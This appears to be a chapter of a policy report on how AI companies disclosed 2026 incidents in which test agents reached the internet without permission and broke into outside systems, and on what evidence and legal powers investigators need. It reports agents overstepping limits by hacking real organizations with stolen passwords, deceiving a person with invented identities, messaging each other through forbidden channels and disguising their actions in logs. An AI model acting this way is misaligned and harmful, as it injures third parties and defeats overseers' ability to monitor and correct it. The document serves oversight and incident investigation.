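Anyone could open an account and test Grok, but the AI agents that attacked other companies in 2026 were running in private tests, so outsiders could see only the traces they left on other people's systems. Between 16 July and 5 August, four companies and a British government institute disclosed incidents involving such agents. No government is known to have ordered them to publish, so the disclosures are good evidence of what AI companies reveal voluntarily.

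| Who disclosed | Date | When it happened | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | 21 July | Same attack, after earlier escapes from 26 May | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | 30 July | From April | Anthropic, in a review it began on 23 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | During the institute's own tests | The institute |
| Meta | 5 August | During a supplier's test, date unclear | Unclear |

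### From Hugging Face's notice to OpenAI's report

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but the company did not know which model powered the agent. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own network, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. OpenAI acknowledged in its August report that Hugging Face had by then replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. By 21 July, when OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack, it had little chance of keeping that secret.

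The first statement, OpenAI (2026), did not give the dates of the attack. Two days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). The following week, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026). In this update, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. It also said it had deactivated the unreleased model involved. In its August report, OpenAI said it had shut down another version from the same model family on 29 July, the day after the update.

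OpenAI published the most damaging facts on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent exchanging messages with other agents and had found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

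On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI's account may not cover these posts. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about them by June and cut off access to the site. If they are right, OpenAI knew about a large part of its agents' activity for weeks before its first statement. But the posts don't prove that the agents were OpenAI's, and if OpenAI replied to Blumenthal, its reply does not seem to be public.

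### Anthropic, Meta and a shared supplier

Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic tried to notify all three on 27 July. The earliest break-in dated from April, but the two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything, so the incidents might have stayed hidden without OpenAI's announcement.

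Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the models' behaviour. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. It said that its models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Like Boeing in the rudder case, Anthropic disclosed the important facts early but interpreted them in its own favour, although it changed its interpretation within weeks and Boeing did not.

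In the second post, Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed mistakes in how it trained its models. In some training runs, it had accidentally rewarded or penalized a model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff had also dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training tasks.

Meta said much less. On 5 August it blamed Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, for accidentally giving a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The news site The Information, citing sources, identified the model and reported that it had altered the victim's systems. It is unclear whether Meta would have disclosed the incident that day if nobody had leaked it.

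Irregular had also run the tests in Anthropic's three incidents, and told Reuters that Meta's incident involved exactly the same problem. OpenAI had also disclosed a case at Irregular. Once Anthropic had named Irregular, Irregular's other customers had good reason to expect questions about their tests. This raised p, the chance that the facts would emerge anyway, in the rule for when companies disclose. An investigator could have asked Irregular for its customer list and network records instead of waiting for each developer to come forward.

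### A government tester with its own records

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed agents' unauthorized actions in its own tests, so it did not have to ask a company what had happened. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the institute ran a fictional hacking exercise 122 times and counted 19 actions it had not authorized, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to trick a real person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and no real-world harm resulted.

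The institute cannot fine AI companies, but it didn't need to because it had records of its own tests. Anthropic promised to investigate with the institute, and OpenAI accepted that its agents had broken the rules on internet access. Running its own tests is a promising approach for a government with weak legal powers, but it shows only how models behave in those tests. OpenAI's most serious incident happened during a test inside the company.

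### Letters from Congress and the states

US officials began by writing letters. On 31 July members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including anything about earlier break-ins by its agents. They warned that if they sued, a court could penalize the company for losing evidence (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general's letter was probably the most useful of the early ones, because OpenAI could not recreate a deleted log, even if it could still answer questions later.

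On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, The Jerusalem Post reported. In the letter to OpenAI, released by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the lawmakers asked the company to answer 23 numbered questions and publish the logs within two weeks. They asked how often in the past year an agent inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. A question this broad, like the FTC's chatbot orders, could have revealed an incident like Alder's February escape.

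The companies could legally have ignored the letters. House Democrats were in the minority, so they could not issue committee subpoenas on their own. The federal law against false statements covers congressional investigations authorized by a committee or another office of Congress, so it may not have applied to the companies' replies. The letters were therefore close to a voluntary request, the weakest level of power.

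Both companies replied anyway, Anthropic on the deadline of 24 August and OpenAI a week later. That was much faster than the 45 days the FTC gave companies in its chatbot study. Neither company released its logs. OpenAI referred the lawmakers to its blog post, a conference talk and other companies' reports. Its reply also described how staff respond to alerts, which it had already published, according to The Next Web (2026).

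In a response on 2 September, Casar (2026) listed nine points that OpenAI had not addressed. Some were requests for promises, such as a guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no company could honestly give. Others concerned basic facts, including how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and what had happened to the passwords and data they took. Casar also noted that OpenAI's reply did not name any government agency it had informed. GovAI reported in September that OpenAI had notified the European Union. If OpenAI had notified the EU before replying to Casar, it left out a fact that would have helped its case.

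Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic the same day, objecting that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. For example, it had not made clear which models and dates its 141,006 test runs covered, or whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July.

OpenAI had promised a technical report by 24 July, so the report can't be credited to the letters. The letters did produce a public list of questions the companies would not answer, which is useful to a later investigator with stronger powers. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), but no further replies seem to be public.

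Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta similar questions. She requested a timeline showing when Meta detected the break-in and when it told the victim, and asked whether it had informed any federal agency. Her deadline was 7 September, and Meta's answer does not seem to be public either.

### The FTC and the European Commission

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It declined to give details, but the New York Post had reported that the investigation had been under way for months (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed.

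News reports don't name the legal instrument, but they suggest an ordinary enforcement investigation rather than a 6(b) study. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarizes reports by CBS and ABC, says the FTC was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and could issue formal demands for information. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that the FTC was also preparing to request documents and executives' testimony. In such cases the FTC normally uses a civil investigative demand, a court-enforceable order for documents, written answers or testimony. Nobody had reported by then that the FTC had sent one.

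CBS also reported that the FTC planned to request information from METR, the research group that had studied OpenAI's transcripts. This would give the FTC a second source that had seen some of the evidence. But if companies expect enforcers to obtain an outside reviewer's notes, they may show reviewers less next time.

The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules or for giving false or incomplete answers to a formal request. It is unclear whether the Commission's earlier questions were formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers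 this kind of testing, so the companies may contest the Commission's authority before they answer fully.

### What a count of incidents can mean

On 26 September Axios reported that AI companies were reviewing tens of thousands of security incidents. That number means little without a definition of an incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, about 700 (one per participating agent) or more than 17,000 (one per recorded action). Two such attacks, counted by action, would be enough to reach the tens of thousands.

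The total could also include alerts that nobody had checked yet. Suppose a company scans 10 million test runs with software that wrongly flags one run in 500. Its staff would have 20,000 cases to review even if no agent had done anything wrong.

Anthropic's figures are more useful because it published both the number of break-ins (six) and the number of runs it had searched (141,006), which gives a rate of about one break-in per 23,500 runs. This rate is not comparable with the UK institute's 19 actions in 122 runs, because the institute counted individual actions, several of which could come from the same run, and deliberately gave its agents internet access. If most of Anthropic's runs were low-risk tests, the rate among its riskier runs could also be much higher.

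As with complaints about chatbots, a company may report more incidents only because it looked harder, so a government that ranked companies by their totals would penalize the most thorough. It would learn more by asking each company how many runs it checked and how, and how many confirmed cases affected someone outside the company. It should also ask whether the company told those people.

### How candid the accounts were

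OpenAI made its first public statement eight weeks after the first unauthorized internet access it has described, and Anthropic made its disclosure about three months after its earliest break-in. By their own account, both companies acted promptly once they discovered the incidents, and Anthropic took only six days to go public. The delay came mostly from poor detection, since the companies had missed or dismissed earlier signs. A penalty for hiding known incidents would not have shortened it much, but a duty to monitor agents and keep records might have.

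None of the accounts is clearly complete. According to Casar, METR and Redwood Research had six days of supervised access to review OpenAI's incident and could examine events from 26 June to 13 July. Other accounts give that period as a single week. Under either version, the reviewers could not study the agents' activity in May or their attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The public knows about both mainly because OpenAI chose to describe them.

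The account of the Hugging Face attack is probably the most accurate, because two companies with different interests compared their records and found the same stolen passwords. Anthropic's victims can check its account against their own servers, but nobody else can, because Anthropic has not named them. OpenAI said that its models can become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, and Anthropic made a similar claim about the safeguards on its public models. Both claims may be right, but outsiders can't verify them because the companies control the relevant records.

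Anthropic has the strongest claim to have disclosed voluntarily, because two of its three victims had noticed nothing and it could not reach the third. OpenAI had little choice about admitting its part in an attack that Hugging Face was already investigating, but it did volunteer that its staff had missed warnings. Meta volunteered the least, as far as the public record shows.

### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

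The companies can reasonably argue that the public learned a great deal without any penalties. OpenAI published evidence that its staff had allowed a test to continue after an alert. Anthropic told organizations about break-ins they would probably never have discovered, and encouraged other developers to search their own records. Both companies also involved METR. Under a threat of heavy fines, their lawyers might have cut much of this, and Anthropic might have hesitated to search for incidents nobody knew about.

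Critics reply that the companies disclosed these incidents only after a victim had caught one. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May but said nothing publicly until July. Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds* that the Hugging Face attack exposed deep flaws in AI regulation as well as in the companies' security. Blumenthal used his letter to argue for his own bill, which would require independent audits.

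The critics have a stronger case about undisclosed incidents, which any list of known cases leaves out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's failure to give Casar a count of incidents for the past year is therefore more worrying than the gaps in their accounts of the incidents they disclosed.

The companies' refusal to publish the logs is easier to defend. Anthropic said it could not yet release most of its transcripts without putting the affected organizations at risk, and logs of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it. Neither risk is a reason to withhold the logs from an investigator who must by law keep them confidential. But Casar had asked for public release and had no power to compel even confidential disclosure, so the companies could refuse without explaining why no official should see the logs.

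## What investigators of a frontier AI incident need to see

The logs that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to publish would show what their agents did. To explain why the agents did it, investigators would also need to know how the companies had trained the models, what the agents could access and what staff knew at the time. Most of this evidence exists only inside the companies, and some of it disappears within seconds.

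### Causes and the evidence for them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods that accident investigators use to study human error. They divide the causes of an AI incident into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the methods used to train it, its system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and its scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools.
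- Contextual factors come from the situation the agent was in, such as a vague task, more permissions than it needed or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handled that situation. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, made a bad decision or carried out a good decision incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

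System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. To trace this chain, investigators need activity logs, which should cover the scaffolding as well as the model and include the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working through a task. They also need documentation of how the developer trained and later changed the model. After a severe incident, they may also need access to the model itself. Finally, they need information about what each of the agent's tools could do, what it returned and any errors.

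Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. In 2025, researchers found that an attacker could get Copilot to reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

The public facts point to causes in all three groups. Microsoft's scaffolding did not filter out the hidden instructions or stop the data from leaving (system). The malicious email was in an inbox that Copilot could read (context). The cognitive error is less clear. The model may have mistaken the instructions for the user's request, or it may have recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft might fix the first problem by marking outside text more clearly, but the second would probably require changes to the model's training.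 The reasoning trace could help show which occurred, but it isn't public. Investigators would also need the change log for Copilot's defences to judge whether the fix addressed the cause or only that attack.

Even complete records may not show what caused an incident. A model's reasoning trace doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the model but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem together.

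### What each level of access can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that an investigator's conclusions depend mainly on how much of the system they can reach. They distinguish three levels of access:

- With white-box access, investigators have the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data and the records of how the developer made it.
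- With grey-box access, they have the logs, prompts, tool records and settings from the model's use, but not the weights or training data.
- With black-box access, they can only observe what goes in and what comes out.

In an invented example, a financial firm uses another company's AI agent to advise clients. The agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The model's developer has white-box access and traces the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm has grey-box access and finds that a suspicious document in the agent's database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the checks on transactions ran as configured. These findings support a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator has black-box access and can show that the agent repeatedly behaved harmfully, but it can't tell whether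 the cause was in the model or its inputs.

These levels are simplifications, since an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt, or the weights but not the training data. White-box methods for linking a behaviour to particular training examples are approximate in large models, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications rather than proof.

The regulator is also better placed in this example than in the 2026 agent incidents, because the financial firm has its own logs and the regulator can compare two accounts. When a developer tests its own agent, no separate firm is using the model, so the developer usually holds all the white-box and grey-box evidence. The victim can see only what reached its servers. Contractors such as Irregular, which ran tests for several developers, are therefore unusually valuable as a second source.

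### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators at a crime scene or after a computer break-in collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems, starting with what disappears fastest:

1. The working memory of the AI chips, which the next request may overwrite
2. The full text the model had in front of it, including its instructions and any documents it had retrieved
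3. Network traffic and tool commands in transit
4. The memory of the computers running the agent
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. Databases that the agent consults, which change as people add or remove documents
7. The agent's saved memory and records of its tool use
8. The model's weights
9. The training data and the history of how the developer made the model

The most durable evidence is often the most useful for finding the cause, but it is also the hardest for the victim to get. Nobody has yet tested this ranking on a large set of real investigations. No investigator can arrive in time for the first four items, so they survive only if the company was already recording them. Quick entry or a preservation order could save the next three. The last two will usually survive a few months of argument in court if nobody deletes them.

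How long logs last depends on the company and the kind of use. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Companies may keep records of internal tests for longer. Anthropic, for example, searched its test records in late July and found a break-in from April.

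The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that this period could end before anyone notices an attack that builds up gradually. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An unreleased model in a private hacking test might not count as high-risk.

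### What an incident report should record

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to propose a list of fields for reports on attacks against AI agents. They say the same description of an agent could be useful when the agent itself causes the harm, and cite the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Their fields fall into three groups:

| Group | What to record |
|---|---|
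| The agent and its path to the incident | Messages, reasoning, the sources of outside data, everything read from or written to memory, and how much autonomy the agent was meant to have and actually had |
| Its capabilities | Tools available and tools used, changes to the operating system, the identity and passwords it used, who delegated the task, and which components it was supposed to trust |
| Its parts and their coordination | The planned and actual arrangement of agents, the rules for coordinating them, and every message between them |

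Several fields record both what the designers intended and what happened. Suppose Alder's design required a person to approve every connection outside the test, but an engineer had turned on automatic approval to save time. A report that gave only the design would make the agent look closely supervised. If the report gave both, investigators would see the difference and know which decision to ask about.

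Investigators need to see the messages between agents because a group of agents can cause harm even when each one works as designed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. An investigator who read only one agent's log could easily miss the scale of this communication.

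Agents can also falsify the evidence. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale. In October METR argued that companies should protect logging tools as critical security infrastructure. Investigators should therefore check agents' logs against network records that the agents couldn't access, and companies should keep logs in a form that shows any later changes.

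### Who holds the evidence and how to get it

The last column of this table gives the weakest power likely to secure each kind of evidence from an unwilling company.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What question it answers | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Developer | Weights often last years, but settings may change with any update | Which system acted? | Demand enforceable in court |
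| Prompts and outputs | Developer or the business using the agent | Often weeks or months, and seconds if nobody logs them | What did the agent receive and produce? | Entry, or a court-enforceable demand with an early order to preserve logs |
| Tool calls | Developer, tool suppliers and victims | As long as each party keeps logs | What did the agent do to other systems? | Voluntary request to victims, and entry or a demand for the rest |
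| Permissions | Developer and its cloud supplier | Until someone changes them, unless a change log exists | What could the agent reach, and who allowed it? | Demand enforceable in court |
| Monitoring alerts | Developer | Depends on company policy | When could staff have known? | Demand enforceable in court |
| Earlier test results | Developer and outside testers | Usually years | Had anyone seen this behaviour before? | Demand enforceable in court |
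| Internal messages | Developer and its staff | Days to years, depending on deletion settings | Who knew, and what did they decide? | Demand enforceable in court, or entry if deletion is likely |
| Interviews | Current and former staff, and contractors | Memories fade within weeks | Why did people act as they did? | Demand enforceable in court |
| Ability to rerun the model | Developer | Until it retires the model or takes the test environment apart | Would it happen again, and what would prevent it? | Entry, plus an explicit right to run tests |

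A willing company can provide all nine without legal compulsion. The last column leaves out duties to cooperate that carry no penalty, because an unwilling company can ignore them, as some companies did in Japan.

A missing alert could mean that nothing happened, that nobody was watching, or that the monitoring failed. In October METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. Investigators should therefore ask which alerts the company received, what it was monitoring on the day of the incident, and how well that monitoring worked.

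The right to rerun a model is the least familiar thing investigators need. A subpoena can compel documents and testimony, but it doesn't clearly oblige a company to run a model for investigators. Taking a copy of the weights wouldn't help much, because a government office may not have the chips or software to run the model. A law would need to require the company to provide the computing power and engineers for tests that investigators design.

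### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

When investigators repeat an incident with the same model and instructions, the agent may behave differently. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can lead to a very different plan. The result can also depend on the model's settings, the contents of its databases, the state of its tools and which version of the model the company's system selects. With hundreds of agents, it can also depend on which agent contacted another first. The victim will probably also have closed the security hole that the agent used.

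The company may also have changed the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links a behaviour to the exact model, settings and data behind it. A company can easily do part of this by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each version of the weights. If it gives the hash to an outsider before an incident, investigators can later check that they are testing the same weights. But no standard method yet covers everything else that affects the model's behaviour.

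Rare behaviour is also hard to reproduce. Suppose an agent escapes in one of every 10,000 runs. A company that launches 30,000 agents should expect about three escapes, but investigators who repeat the test 1,000 times have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. If they see none, they have learned little about whether the original escape happened as the logs indicate.

Reruns are more useful for comparing conditions. Investigators could run Alder's test 500 times with the leaked password available and 500 times without it, against a copy of Birch's servers on a sealed network. If the agent broke in 40 times with the password and twice without it, the password was probably a major cause, even if no run matched the original. Investigators could test Alder's proposed fix the same way. The network would need better containment than the first test had, or the investigation could cause another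 incident.

METR proposed a similar approach in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR said outside researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In a more thorough inquiry, they could remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

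The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack could not run the most important of these tests because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but a government could require the company to keep a working copy for supervised tests.

### Obstacles and remedies

Companies have good reasons to protect some of this evidence. Details of how a frontier developer trains its models could help competitors, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to publish its secrets. They also note that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead companies to report less. To protect these secrets, investigators could examine the full training record in confidence and publish only the part that explains the cause. If the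 company objects to publication, someone else should decide, as the NTSB does when it needs confidential information to support a key finding.

Users' privacy requires similar care because prompts can contain medical details, passwords or business plans. Investigators can replace names with codes, search logs automatically and open only the relevant conversations. For public reports, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with categories broad enough that each covers several reports. Privacy is a much weaker objection when an agent escapes from an internal test, since the test logs may contain little or no customer data. But they may contain the victim's data, so the victim should have a say in how investigators handle them.

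Investigators rarely need to take away a copy of a frontier model's weights. A stolen copy could be very dangerous, and a government that collected copies from several developers would be an obvious target for spies. Ezell and colleagues recommend on-site access or special connections that let investigators examine a model's internal workings while it stays on the company's computers. The company could see what is being tested, so investigators should bring their own test questions and keep their own record of the results.

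Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so Alder can't hide an alert by emailing it to its lawyers. After an incident, companies often have outside lawyers hire the technical experts, hoping privilege will cover the experts' report, but this can fail. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One, a bank, to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a data breach. An investigator can demand a list of every document the company withholds and the reason for each.

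Companies may also worry that if they show a privileged document to the government, plaintiffs will be able to demand it too. American law already lets banks give privileged material to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else. A law on AI incidents could include the same rule.

Evidence held abroad is harder to get for an investigator that can't punish anyone. Most treaties for sharing evidence between governments cover criminal cases, so a no-blame inquiry may not qualify. Aviation has a better arrangement under Annex 13, which lets the country that designed or built an aircraft appoint a representative to take part in another country's investigation. An equivalent for AI would let Japanese investigators work with an American body that could visit a developer in California, but the United States would first need to create that body.

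Governments also lack people who can do this work. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR estimates that they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. That is an eighth of the $3.2 million in the Cyber Safety Review Board's charter. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". For this, the team mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident.

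A government could hire independent evaluators for a single case, as the NTSB borrows engineers from manufacturers. It should use AI from a different developer to read the logs and have people check a random sample. The investigators, not the company, must choose that sample. If 1 percent of 1,300 transcripts contain a serious problem, a random sample of 100 has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 97 percent chance.

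Investigators need expertise as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### What companies now let outsiders see

Companies have given outside researchers much more access in 2026, all of it voluntary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have even more access, equal to that of employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened much earlier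 in development.

OpenAI's terms for the August investigation were much narrower. OpenAI gave the researchers only six days and a limited range of dates, excluded its own response to the attack from their remit, and could redact anything not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

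METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. A government investigator with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about losing access.

In October Anthropic went further. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it has started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

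*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published three weeks later, shows how much the right to redact can matter. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR said that much of it could support several interpretations.

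OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce differ in length and subject. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception.

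OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Both the criticism and the praise are fair. Assessors should learn far more in four months inside a company than in six days, but a fixed scope can exclude the event that investigators most need to understand.

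### What a government inquiry would need beyond this

Embedded evaluators mainly assess risks, but they could make it much easier for an investigator to reconstruct an incident and what people did about it. They already know the company's systems, and they may have recorded a model's behaviour before the incident. If METR's staff had been working at Alder in February, they might have learned of the first escape when it happened. The government would need a legal right to ask them about it, because a confidentiality agreement could otherwise stop them from answering.

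The government would also need to decide for itself which dates to examine and which questions to ask, and change them as it learned more. In the Hugging Face case, this would have meant tracing the agents' activity back to May and examining why staff let the test continue after an alert. It would have to interview the people who made those decisions, with their managers out of the room, and speak to former employees.

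Some of the most useful evidence would come from outside the developer. Investigators would need records from victims, testing contractors and cloud companies, none of which are bound by an agreement between a developer and its evaluators.

Finally, the inquiry would have to cover companies that haven't voluntarily given outsiders access. Anthropic and OpenAI can each end or narrow their access programmes, and a developer with more to hide may never start one. After an incident at such a company, investigators may have only days to save the logs, which is too little time to negotiate the kind of access that METR and Apollo now have.

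## Proposals to compel answers while keeping investigation separate from punishment

A law could set the terms of access before an incident, so that investigators don't have to negotiate them while a company's logs expire. Most proposals combine several measures, and each adds something different to a basic power to investigate.

Mandatory reporting lets the government learn of an incident even if no victim has noticed it. A duty to preserve evidence keeps logs from expiring, and a subpoena lets investigators obtain the records behind a company's summary. Penalties for non-cooperation and limits on how answers can be used both make answering more attractive than silence. Whistleblower protection helps if managers decide to say nothing. If a separate agency handles enforcement, investigators can truthfully tell witnesses that the investigating agency doesn't punish anyone.

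### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Same definition as California | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure |
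| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
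| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to follow up | Attorney general can sue | Office can write rules, and attorney general can sue | Commission can demand documents and test the model |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group, write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

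In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the attack on Hugging Face arguably met some of these conditions, but that it would be hard to show that it met the last one because the public didn't yet know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August report showed that they had, but METR could discover this only because OpenAI had let it investigate. If a duty to report depends on a condition like this, people may need the results of an investigation to know whether the company had to report anything.

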